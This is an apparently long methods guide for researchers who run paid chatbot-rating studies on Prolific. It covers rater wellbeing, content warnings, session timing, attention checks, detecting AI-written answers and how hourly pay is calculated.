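Questionnaires can overstate how many people have a disorder, so the 25.9% figure is probably higher than the true share of moderators with PTSD. In a second sample, Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The interviewers still rated the moderators' symptoms as considerably more severe than the other group's, though mostly below the level of a disorder.

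A rater who spends 20 minutes on toxic replies sees far less toxic material than a moderator sees in a week. But raters may take many such studies from different teams, and no single team knows the total. They also tend to work alone. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression. The survey can't establish the cause, since people who feel bad may also talk less, but the finding is still a reason to let raters discuss upsetting work with friends or a therapist.

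### Being misled, persuaded or attached

A rater who compares answers about tenants' rights may remember a wrong one and act on it in a dispute with a landlord. Researchers can reduce this risk by linking to reliable advice at the end of the task. Persuasion is harder to undo. In the experiments on conspiracy theories and social media described earlier, chatbots shifted people's beliefs, so a team testing a chatbot on political questions should warn raters of this possibility even if it only wants to measure quality.

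In longer studies, raters may also become attached to the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of a language model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation. People with the warmer versions scored about 6 percentage points higher on sadness when conversations ended. Talking to the model for four weeks had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

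This sadness increased over the month in every version, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The end of a study can therefore cause some distress. Researchers can't avoid this entirely, but they can give the end date on the consent page and remind participants a few days before.

Evidence about dependence from other trials is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants came from the recruitment platform CloudResearch and received $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted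 for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They recruited 183 people on Prolific and assigned them to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This finding is relevant to the warning by Shmueli and colleagues about game-like tasks, since a rating site that awards points for each comparison may be harder to leave than one that offers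 friendly conversation.

Studies of existing users are more worrying. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, although most participants had used AI for practical purposes rather than company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being. That study was observational, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or behavioural addiction.

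Raters are unlikely to become dependent on an AI system during a 15-minute product test, and a warning about dependence would distract them from more likely harms. But participants who will spend a month having personal conversations with a chatbot designed to be warm should be told that some people become attached and that the team will cut off access on a set date.

### What ratings and transcripts reveal

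Raters can also reveal more about themselves than they intend. Live conversations fall into the highest risk level set by Shmueli and colleagues, because raters write half of the transcript. Raters may write freely, too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, willingness to share personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, and the warmer versions raised it further.

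Researchers sometimes expose workers' identities themselves. Shmueli and colleagues found a paper with a figure that ranked its crowdworkers and identified them by their traceable MTurk IDs. MTurk workers also revealed their email addresses when they wrote to a researcher with a question. Eligibility filters add to the problem. If a team recruits only people with a certain political affiliation or financial situation, a reader who identifies a worker in the dataset also learns that the worker has that trait.

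Researchers should tell raters which data they will keep, including response times, because "Your answers are confidential" doesn't describe the privacy risks. They should also ask raters not to put names, employers or medical details into a chat unless the study needs them.

### When does a rating task exceed minimal risk?

A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely and no more severe than that of daily life or routine tests. Minimal-risk research can qualify for expedited review. Shmueli and colleagues point out that exposing crowdworkers to sensitive content may pose more than minimal risk.

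The tenancy study stays within the limit because boredom or an evasive answer is no worse than what people experience when they look something up online.

Suppose a team asks gay raters to spend 45 minutes provoking a chatbot into homophobic abuse. An ethics board should treat this task as more than minimal risk, because a similar session caused worrying reactions in a quarter of the participants whom Kim and colleagues had screened. The team would then be ineligible for the waiver that lets researchers leave elements out of the consent process. The risk is not minimal just because many gay people already see such abuse online. People can usually scroll past an insult, whereas these raters have to provoke it, read it and grade it. And if the abuse a group suffers counted as its ordinary daily life, researchers could expose the worst-treated people to the most abuse and still call the risk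 minimal.

Tasks with rare but severe content are harder to classify. If one reply in 100 describes torture, the risk from any single reply is small, but a rater who scores 200 has about an 87% chance of reading at least one such description (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, if the replies are drawn independently). Boards should therefore assess the risk of the whole session. The harm also varies by rater, because a description that most raters soon forget may be very distressing for someone who has survived an assault.

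### Do content warnings reduce distress?

Content warnings don't seem to make upsetting material less upsetting. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of the available experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. Twelve reports met their criteria, according to Life in Mind's page of the same title. Bridgland and colleagues found that warnings had no effect on how people felt about negative material, but reliably made them feel worse while waiting for it. Warnings either had no effect on whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to engage with it.

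One explanation is that a warning tells people something bad is coming without helping them cope with it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, Bridgland wants to study training in emotional regulation further. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, cautions that studies have defined and measured warnings differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

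It is also unclear how far the results apply to raters. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) note in *Worker Discretion Advised* that research on content warnings has focused on social media audiences rather than paid crowdworkers. A rater has a financial reason to ignore a warning, but may be able to choose another study that pays as much. Measuring distress only among people who saw the material misses any benefit to those who read the warning and left.

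A content warning can help raters give informed consent even if it doesn't make the material less distressing for those who continue. A rater whose brother recently killed himself, for example, needs to know that a study is about suicide before deciding whether to take part. Leaving out the warning to spare raters some anxiety would take that decision away from them. The slight anxiety a warning causes is justified for content that some people would refuse to see, but not for every mildly unpleasant sentence.

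If warnings change who takes part, they may also change the results. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If a warning about homophobic replies leads more gay raters to decline, the remaining raters may judge the chatbot safer than it is. This is a reason to recruit more people from the affected group and to report how many declined, but it doesn't justify withholding the warning.

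### A vague and a specific warning for the same task

Suppose raters will score 80 chatbot replies to hateful prompts. The team could put this in the study's listing: "Warning: this study may contain sensitive content."

Researchers could write: "You will read 80 chatbot replies and rate how harmful each is. About 20 contain racist or homophobic insults, and about five describe violence in detail. There are no images or sexual content. You can skip any reply and still get full pay."

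The short version barely helps workers decide whether to take part, because it could equally describe a survey about salaries. Qian and colleagues interviewed 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees, and found that they understood "sensitive" in different ways. One task designer thought it meant private information about the workers, while another compared it to Netflix's warnings about nudity, violence and drugs.

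The specific version is 43 words long and takes about 11 seconds to read. It describes what kind of content raters should expect, how much of it there is and what they can do about it. Counts are more useful than rates because rates can mislead. One platform employee suggested telling workers that their chance of seeing a type of harmful content is 1 in 100, but if that is the chance per reply, a rater who has to read 200 replies should expect to see about two harmful ones.

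To write such a warning, the team has to know what is in its material. Before recruiting anyone, it can count the harmful replies of each type, perhaps with an automated classifier and a human check. It can't do this for a live chatbot, so it should describe the worst replies from its pilot sessions and say that raters may see worse.

Some task designers interviewed by Qian and colleagues feared that detailed warnings would deter workers. That may happen, but a vague label can also deter people who imagine something worse than the task contains. The interviews don't show which effect is larger, but a team could find out by randomly varying the warning in its listings. Workers generally valued clear, specific warnings, although some cared more about whether a task was fun or paid well.

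The best place for the warning is the listing, where raters can read it before they sign up. Kim and colleagues disclosed the risk of offensive content in their recruitment announcement and explained the consent form aloud at the start of the session. Few online studies can explain the form aloud, but all of them can disclose the risk when recruiting.

### Protecting raters during the task

Topic filters let people decide once which material they want to avoid. Prolific lets researchers mark a study as sensitive and add keywords. In the interviews by Qian and colleagues, some workers wanted to block specific topics, while others feared losing income and preferred to judge each task by its warning. One worker realized that she never wanted to see people getting injured only after a task had shown her a violent fight. Filters therefore can't replace the option to leave a task, and they work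 only if researchers label their studies correctly. The interviews recorded what workers wanted but did not test whether filters reduce harm.

Letting raters skip items without losing pay is probably the most useful protection, because it works even when the warning was wrong or the rater misjudged it. One worker told Qian and colleagues about finishing a stressful task because it had no way to skip the worst parts. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, and only one of their 20 participants did, ten minutes early. This is encouraging for researchers who may worry that people would skip everything and collect the money, but it is weak evidence for online studies because those participants were on a video call with the researchers.

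If raters skip the most hateful replies, the average score of the rest will make the chatbot look better than it is. The team should record which replies raters skip and treat a high skip rate as a finding about the chatbot.

The evidence for limits on exposure is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits, but in their international sample, hours of distressing content per day did not predict symptom severity. They cite two earlier surveys of moderators that linked more exposure to more distress. The most affected people may also have quit before the survey, hiding an effect of long hours. A limit is still sensible because it has little downside, but even a short session can be upsetting, as the 45-minute Korean study found. Pendse and colleagues also suggest giving red-teamers varied projects, an idea they borrow from social work and do not test.

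Social media platforms blur graphic images until the user chooses to see them. Raters could similarly decide from a caption whether to open an image, or judge a blurred version when the details don't matter. Qian and colleagues report that the effectiveness of social media warnings, including these overlays, remains contested. Gauthier and colleagues recommend interface features to reduce intrusive memories, but did not test any. Blurring will be of little use when raters need to see small details, for example to judge whether a generated wound looks real.

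Many studies give participants a list of support contacts. The organisers of the image red-teaming exercise described in *Going PLACES* (2026) warned students in person about distressing content, let them drop out without consequences and provided links to psychological help. Kim and colleagues did more. A certified counselling psychologist helped design their safeguards, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Participants also had a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling contacts. The study can't show whether the breathing exercise helped, because the team measured distress only before it.

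A team with 300 raters on Prolific can't watch each of them, but it can list helplines for the countries where they live and have someone answer messages while the study runs. *AURA* (2024) argues that people who work with harmful content need individual support, and that organisations need to promote this support as well as offer it.

Researchers can also screen out vulnerable people. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who reported trauma symptoms and gave them information about counselling. But screening means asking strangers about their mental health, which creates a new privacy risk, and five bad reactions still occurred. Outside high-risk studies, a specific warning is usually better because people can exclude themselves without telling anyone why.

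Extra pay compensates workers for harder work but doesn't make it safer. One worker Qian and colleagues interviewed earned about $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and several suggested $30 to $50. Some task designers were willing to pay more, while others feared that the money would attract people who would otherwise avoid the work. A platform employee proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and five additional harmless ones for the same pay. Those who accepted the harmful question would save time instead of earning extra, and those who refused it could still earn the full amount. This would work only if the team had enough harmless questions that it needed answered.

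## How should a rating session be structured?

A good rating session ends before raters get tired, and its rules never cost a careful rater money. Researchers can control most of this because they choose the number of items, the time estimate and the checks. They should test these choices on a few people before recruiting everyone.

### The pilot and the time estimate

Raters use the time estimate to judge whether a study is worth taking, and Prolific uses it to set the maximum time, which the researcher can't change. A low estimate therefore lowers raters' hourly pay and makes them more likely to time out.

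Prolific's *Bulk rejecting exceptionally fast submissions* recommends estimating how long a task takes by timing friends or colleagues, or by running a small pilot on the platform. The pilot is better, because colleagues often know the subject and read the task faster. Turkopticon (2014) warns that experts always underestimate how long novices need, and that workers may rush a task that takes longer than estimated.

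Researchers who use Prolific tend to overestimate how long their studies will take. Staff at Prolific and the experiment platform Gorilla analysed 152,127 Prolific studies from 2022 in *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023). The median estimate was 10 minutes and the median actual time was 8.43, although these medians don't show how many studies ran over. Pilots don't remove the error entirely. *Mind the Style* (2026) used pilots to estimate 12 minutes for a chatbot task and 5 for a control task, but the tasks took 10 and 6 minutes on average.

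Averages also hide large differences between raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each rater compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds per pair and the slowest's was 418. At those speeds, the whole job would take the fastest rater 1.8 hours and the slowest about seven. A team should therefore look at its slower pilot raters too, and could set its time estimate at the point by which three-quarters of all pilot raters had finished.

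### Instructions, practice and order

Practice items let raters learn the task before their answers count. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), workers judged which of two tasks takes longer. They started with eight practice comparisons that had an objectively correct answer, and the researchers removed the data of anyone who got fewer than seven right. A team that studies preferences can also use clear-cut practice pairs, such as a reply that answers the question and one that ignores it. The time estimate and the pay should cover practice, since it is part of the work.

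Page layout can change the ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets as hateful or offensive. When both questions were on one screen, participants labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. In a version with a different question order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. A team should therefore settle the layout during the pilot and keep it fixed afterwards.

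Earlier items can also affect later ratings. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that several very subjective texts in a row led to lower subjectivity scores for the texts that followed. Randomising the order of items for each rater keeps this effect from always falling on the same items, though it doesn't remove it. When raters compare two replies, researchers should also randomise which one appears on the left, as *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did.

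### How long are recent studies?

Many recent evaluations on Prolific take between 10 minutes and an hour. The live-conversation study in *Watching AI Think* (2026) lasted 9 to 10 minutes. Participants in *Beyond Labels* (2026) answered 50 quick questions about words in about 20 minutes, including the instructions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), experienced fact-checkers completed an average of 18 items in 53 minutes.

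The number of items is a poor guide to how tiring a session is. The word questions took 24 seconds each, while the fact-checking items took about three minutes. Each person in *Aligning to Illusions* compared 20 pairs of replies, which could take a short or long time depending on how much there was to read.

### Fatigue, carelessness and drop-out

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who rate chatbots, so researchers have to rely on findings from surveys and labelling projects. Jeong and colleagues, cited in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, found that people taking a 2.5-hour survey were 10% to 64% more likely to skip questions near the end than at the beginning. Raters who must answer every question to get paid can't skip, but they may start clicking without reading. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes "straight-lining",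 in which people give every question the same answer.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were labelling without much thought.

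Fatigue may not be the main cause. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The students spread the later batches over more days, perhaps because of university deadlines. People who work at the same time may apply more similar standards or compare answers. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but they could still talk. The project lasted more than two months, so it is weak evidence about what happens between the 20th and 40th minute of a single session.

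Difficulty seems to affect drop-out at least as much as length. In an experiment summarised in *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation*, adding 12 questions to an easy questionnaire made no significant difference, but adding 12 harder questions to a difficult one led another 6% of people to leave. In *Implications for Electronic Surveys in Inpatient Settings*, 15% to 20% of hospital patients dropped out within the first 100 items, and more abandoned a 174-item version than a 111-item one. On Gorilla, longer studies didn't have a larger share of unfinished sessions.

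Raters on Prolific who leave a session early normally lose their pay, so tired raters may stay and answer badly. A low drop-out rate therefore doesn't prove that a paid session is comfortable.

None of these studies establishes a maximum length for a rating session. A team can look for its own limit by repeating a few items without telling raters which ones. Some inconsistency is normal. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators changed 19 and 13 of their 80 repeated labels. If raters become less consistent as the session goes on, it may be too long.

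### Breaks and separate sessions

A short break costs little, but Prolific's time limit covers the whole session, so the team should include the break in its estimate of the session's length and pay raters for it. Raters should be free to skip the break.

Longer jobs are better split into sessions. According to Prolific's *What if my study is time sensitive?*, the platform can't guarantee that participants will return at a set time. A team can publish each session as a separate study, so that someone who misses the second still receives full pay for the first. If the team runs a single study with several parts, Prolific asks it to consider paying people for the parts they completed.

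Raters' standards can also shift between sessions. One of the two annotators with repeated labels marked 5.6% of one group of items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second batch, which was labeled on a different day. A few practice items at the start of every session may keep standards steadier.

Splitting the work into very short sessions makes raters spend much of their time on consent and instructions, because each session needs its own introduction.

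### Prolific's rules on checks and rejection

Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows two types of attention check. One is an explicit instruction, such as "click 'Strongly disagree' for this question". The other is an absurd statement, such as a claim that one swims across the Atlantic to work every day, which raters answer on a scale without a neutral option. Checks must be easy to read and can't rely on memory or prior knowledge.

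A comprehension check tests whether a rater has understood the instructions. It must come at the start, leave the instructions available and allow at least two tries. It can't require a written answer.

The table combines these rules with Prolific's *Who should I reject?* and Prolific's *Can I screen participants within my study?*.

| What happened | What the researcher may do |
|---|---|
| The rater failed attention checks | Reject after one failure in a study under five minutes, or after two in a longer study |
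| The rater failed a comprehension check twice | Ask for a return, but never reject |
| The rater no longer matches the study's eligibility filters | Ask for a return, but never reject |
| The rater fails a requirement that Prolific has no filter for | Screen the rater out through Prolific's paid screening tool |
| The rater finished exceptionally fast | Reject if the time is at least three standard deviations below the mean |
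| The rater worked slowly | No rejection |
| The rater scored badly on the task itself | Exclude the data, but pay |
| The rater wrote gibberish or a few words instead of a paragraph | Reject for low effort, if the instructions were clear |
| The study had a technical fault | No rejection if the rater wasn't to blame |

Raters who time out typically go unpaid, even if they answered every question, according to Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*. Prolific asks researchers to approve timed-out submissions where possible if the rater clearly worked in good faith, especially if the estimated completion time was too low.

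Prolific's rule on speed sets the threshold for rejection at three standard deviations below the mean completion time, which can be impossible to reach. If a study takes 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of seven, the threshold is minus one minute. But Prolific also automatically flags exceptionally fast submissions, by criteria it doesn't disclose, and lets researchers reject all of them at once. These rejections don't count towards Prolific's limit on rejections in each study.

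Appealing against such a rejection can be confusing. In *Why was my submission rejected?*, Prolific advises participants to message the researcher, but it tells researchers that they can't overturn the decision and don't have to reply. Prolific's support team reviews these cases. A team that wants to be fair should leave automatic rejection off, as it is by default, and look at each flagged submission. Speed alone can mislead. The study of story pairs kept its fastest rater, a professional reader whose pace was steady and whose scores didn't distort the results.

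### How a bad check turns honest work into unpaid work

Careful people also fail attention checks, and Prolific's *Failed attention checks* explains that this is more likely when the check looks like the many similar questions around it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gordon and Cozzolino, 2024) found that the most common type of check was very poor at separating attentive from inattentive people.

Adding more attention checks can make rejection less fair. Suppose an attentive rater has a 5% chance of missing each check, independent of the others, and the researcher rejects anyone who misses two or more. With two checks, about 0.25% of attentive raters would lose their pay. With six checks, 3.3% would, or about ten people in a study of 300. A team that uses more than two checks should therefore tolerate more misses.

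Failing an item from the task itself is a weaker reason to reject a participant than failing an attention check. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), participants judged whether images were in the right order, and the researchers rejected anyone who failed two of the three very easy sequences they used as attention checks. Because these sequences were task items, under Prolific's current rules they look more like a measure of accuracy, which can justify excluding data but not withholding pay.

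Inconsistent answers are also a poor reason to withhold pay. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* repeated five pairs with the sides swapped and removed the data of workers who contradicted themselves on more than two. If honest raters changed their minds as often as the less consistent of the two annotators described earlier, about 9% of them would fail this test by chance. Losing their data may be acceptable, but failing the test would not be a good reason to refuse them payment. For the same reason, Turkopticon tells researchers not to reject workers just because they disagree with the majority.

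*Hey, guess what* (2026) shows how little it can cost to pay participants who fail attention checks and replace their data. In one experiment, nine of 354 participants failed the checks. The researchers still paid eight of them, partly because they had switched on automatic approval, and recruited replacements.

### Answers written by AI

Prolific doesn't allow participants to use AI unless the researcher asks for it (Prolific's *Submission guidelines*). Some participants still paste in chatbot answers, and an AI agent can now complete a whole survey on its own.

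Pasted answers are the more common problem. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They suspected participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every written question, or who admitted using AI, but they couldn't confirm who had used it. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 30.7% of participants did at least one. A ten-minute version on Prolific had slightly fewer suspected cases than the five-minute one, so they found no sign that longer surveys lead more people to use AI.

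Many researchers still use writing style to judge whether a response is AI-written. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had noticed AI-written responses in their own studies, 63.6% cited an AI-like style as a sign. This puts fluent writers at risk of being wrongly suspected. Xu and Malkin's human judges cleared 11 people whom the behavioural signs had flagged and suspected six whom those signs had not flagged.

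Prolific's authenticity checks analyse behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, rather than the wording of responses. Haycraft Mee (2026) reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that 98.7% of flags for AI-written text are correct and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks* that a separate check for automated agents correctly classified all 125 people and all 125 agent-completed surveys in a test. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agents and wrongly flagged 14% of the people. Visual illusions caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29% of the people.

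Even with no false alarms among 125 people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. The evidence comes mostly from Prolific, which sells access to its participants. Gordon and colleagues later used the agent check on 5,200 respondents from several platforms, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They found likely agents in under 1% of responses from 12 providers and about 16% on MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

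The 98.7% figure for AI-written text also depends on how many raters cheat. Suppose 1,000 raters write answers and 1% use AI, about the rate that Guntuku found. Even if the check caught all ten, it would also flag about six of the 990 honest raters, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. If 8% used AI, the check would flag about as many honest raters, but only about 6% of the flags would be wrong.

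Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells researchers not to use its agent check or its text check when participants must use AI tools, which would seem to include conversations with a chatbot. Researchers should also avoid the agent check if the study requires accessibility tools, and the text check if answers are very short or require outside research. Some teams build their own checks. For example, the chatbot study in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) included buttons that automated agents could see but people couldn't. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that hidden text can catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology.

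### Before refusing to pay

Preventing raters from using AI is fairer than trying to detect it afterwards. Prolific recommends telling them not to use AI and explaining why, and cites a study in which this cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Haycraft Mee reports a larger reduction, 61%, in Prolific's own tests. Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" to an open question.

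Researchers who record keystrokes or mouse movements should say so on the consent page, as Xu and Malkin did, and should state in advance what counts as misuse, since a rater may see no harm in using a chatbot to correct grammar.

If an authenticity check flags a response, the researcher should read it, ask the rater for an explanation and look for a second, independent sign of AI use before rejecting it. Prolific permits rejection only if the answer is clearly not authentic, and offers to review uncertain cases. Its *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that a flag is "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision", but repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, which Prolific's support team can't lift or shorten.

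If doubt remains, the researcher should pay the rater and exclude the data. A mistaken payment costs the team a few pounds, while a mistaken rejection costs the rater the same amount and damages their record. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected.

### A timetable for a 30-minute study

Suppose the team studying tenancy advice wants raters to compare pairs of chatbot replies of about 120 words each. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs just over a minute to read a short question and both replies. Allowing 90 seconds per pair leaves about 20 seconds to choose.

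| Minutes | Part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Consent page and a question about what happens to the pay if a rater stops early | Raters can leave before they have done any work, and they have to use the information |
| 2–3 | Eligibility question, with payment for anyone screened out | People who don't qualify lose a minute or two instead of half an hour |
| 3–5 | Instructions, with a comprehension check on the same page | Raters can reread the instructions and try again |
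| 5–8 | Two practice pairs with explanations | Early mistakes don't affect the results |
| 8–17 | Six pairs in random order, and one attention check | Raters do half the work while they are fresh |
| 17–19 | Optional break | Raters can rest without losing pay |
| 19–28 | Six more pairs, the last repeating an early one with the sides swapped, and a second attention check | The team can see whether raters become less consistent, and nobody loses pay over a single missed check |
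| 28–30 | Optional comments, then a closing page with reliable tenancy advice, a contact address and an automatic return to Prolific | Raters can report problems, learn which claims were wrong and submit without copying a code |

Each rater judges 11 different pairs, so 300 raters would provide 3,300 judgements plus 300 repeats. A 15-minute version would be less efficient because, even without the break, the opening and closing parts would take ten minutes and leave time for only three pairs.

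The team should first pay about 20 people to complete a pilot session. If their median time is 33 minutes, the team can drop two pairs or raise both the time estimate and the reward. It should also count how many people fail each attention check. If several pilot raters miss the same check but answer everything else sensibly, the team should rewrite it before anyone's pay depends on it.

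## How is the hourly rate calculated, and what do raters earn?

Because rewards on Prolific are fixed, a rater's hourly pay depends on how long the task takes. The effective hourly rate is the reward divided by the time the task actually took, expressed per hour:

effective hourly rate = reward ÷ minutes taken × 60

A rater who receives £3 for 20 minutes of work earns £9 an hour, and one who takes 30 minutes earns £6. The hourly rate also depends on whose time researchers use, whether they include bonuses, and whether they count unpaid time between tasks.

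### Prolific's minimum

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. The minimum used to be £5 or $6.50. Haycraft Mee (2022) announced the increase on April 21, 2022, in *We've increased the minimum participant reward*, and cited the rising cost of living. It was the first increase since 2014, and as of November 2026 Prolific had not made another.

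The UK minimum wage has since risen. From April 2026, it is £12.71 an hour for people aged 21 and over and £10.85 for those aged 18 to 20, according to the Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026). Prolific's £6 floor is 47% of the adult rate, and the recommended £9 is 71%. In 2021, the old £5 floor was 56% of the £8.91 adult rate, so the floor has fallen relative to the legal minimum despite rising from £5 to £6. In the United States, $8 is slightly above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states. Minimum wage laws generally don't cover self-employed people, so these comparisons don't show that anyone has broken the law.

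The base reward alone has to meet Prolific's minimum, since bonuses and raffle prizes don't count towards it. If a study has several waves, each wave must meet the minimum separately.

When a study opens, its hourly rate is based on the researcher's estimate of how long it will take. Once raters start finishing, Prolific recalculates the rate from their median completion time, so a few people who leave the page open for a long time barely affect it.

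### When a task takes longer than expected

Suppose a team pays £1.50 to compare some chatbot replies and estimates the task will take 10 minutes. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong.

| Median time | Effective hourly rate | Top-up per rater to reach £6 | Top-up per rater to reach £9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £9.00 | None | None |
| 14 minutes | £6.43 | None | £0.60 |
| 16 minutes | £5.63 | £0.10 | £0.90 |
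| 20 minutes | £4.50 | £0.50 | £1.50 |

At 14 minutes, Prolific shows the researcher an alert that pay has fallen below the original estimate and recommends a top-up, but doesn't require one. At 16 minutes, it also sends an email and requires the extra 10p per rater. The 90p needed to restore the original £9 an hour remains optional. With 300 raters, the required top-up would cost the team £30 and the full one £270, before Prolific's fee.

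A team can therefore advertise £9 an hour, end up paying £6 and still comply with the rules. Prolific gives later raters some protection by showing them the actual hourly rate next to the intended one, but the first raters see only the estimate.

If a study's estimated rate is £9 an hour, participants can take 50% longer than estimated before the rate falls to the £6 minimum. If the estimated rate is already £6, the team would owe a top-up if the median completion time were even slightly longer than estimated.

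The researcher corrects the pay with a tool that raises everyone's reward, either to the minimum or to the original rate. The tool becomes available after the researcher has approved one submission or filled half of the places. Raters whose work is already approved receive a second payment, which may be as small as a penny. Prolific can suspend researchers who don't pay, and it tells participants to get in touch if the money hasn't arrived within 22 days.

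### Who loses when the median passes?

When the median hourly rate is above the minimum, only the faster half of raters are guaranteed fair pay. *Fair compensation of crowdsourcing work* (Salminen, Kamel and colleagues, 2022) analysed the completion times of 363 people in three Prolific studies, and included only those who had passed the attention checks.

In one of the studies, 143 people received £2 for reading three fictional user profiles and answering questions about them, which was estimated to take 15 minutes. The median time was 12.33 minutes, which gives £9.73 an hour, above the UK minimum wage of £8.72 at the time. Prolific would not flag this study today, even though 61 participants (42.7%) earned less than that minimum. The slowest quarter took at least 21.4 minutes, so they earned at most £5.61 an hour. The slowest person took almost 56 minutes and earned £2.16 an hour.

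The choice of average also affects the hourly rate. Dividing total pay by the total hours people spent gives only £7.28 an hour, because a few slow participants raised the mean time to 16.48 minutes. Averaging each person's hourly rate instead gives £9.85, because the fastest participants have very high rates. A paper could use correct arithmetic to report that this study paid either well above the minimum wage or well below it.

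Participants may have been slow for reasons other than carelessness. Across the three studies, Americans took about five minutes longer than British participants after adjustment for age and sex, neither of which made a significant difference. Salminen and colleagues point out that someone with a visual impairment may do a task just as well but more slowly, though they didn't measure disability. Some of the longest times may include interruptions, so the lowest hourly rates are probably underestimates.

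Fixed rewards also overpay many people. Another of the three studies was estimated to take 15 minutes but took less than six on average, and participants earned an average of £27.40 an hour. Overall, 279 of the 363 people earned more than the minimum wage. Fixed rewards are a problem for evaluation studies because a rater who reads both chatbot replies carefully earns less per hour than one who skims them.

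One remedy is to base the reward on a slower rater's time. To pay £9 an hour to someone who needed 21.4 minutes, the team would have had to set the reward at £3.21 instead of £2. Three-quarters of the participants would then have earned at least £9 an hour, but the study would have cost 60% more. Salminen and colleagues also propose bonuses after the study, which could go only to raters who earned too little. This would be cheaper, but raters who knew about the bonuses in advance would have a reason to work slowly.

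### How bonuses change the picture

The same study can look badly or well paid depending on whether the hourly rate includes bonuses. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people on Prolific each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could delegate each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They received £2.50 for about 25 minutes, or £6 an hour, plus 10p for each correct decision. Average total pay was £4.40, which Erlei and colleagues report as £10.56 an hour.

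Both figures are correct, but neither is an amount every participant could count on. The average bonus of £1.90 corresponds to 19 correct decisions out of 30. At the same pace, a participant who got all 30 right would have earned £13.20 an hour. Each decision had two possible answers, so a participant who guessed at random would typically have got half right and earned £9.60 an hour. The £6 figure therefore understates what most participants could expect.

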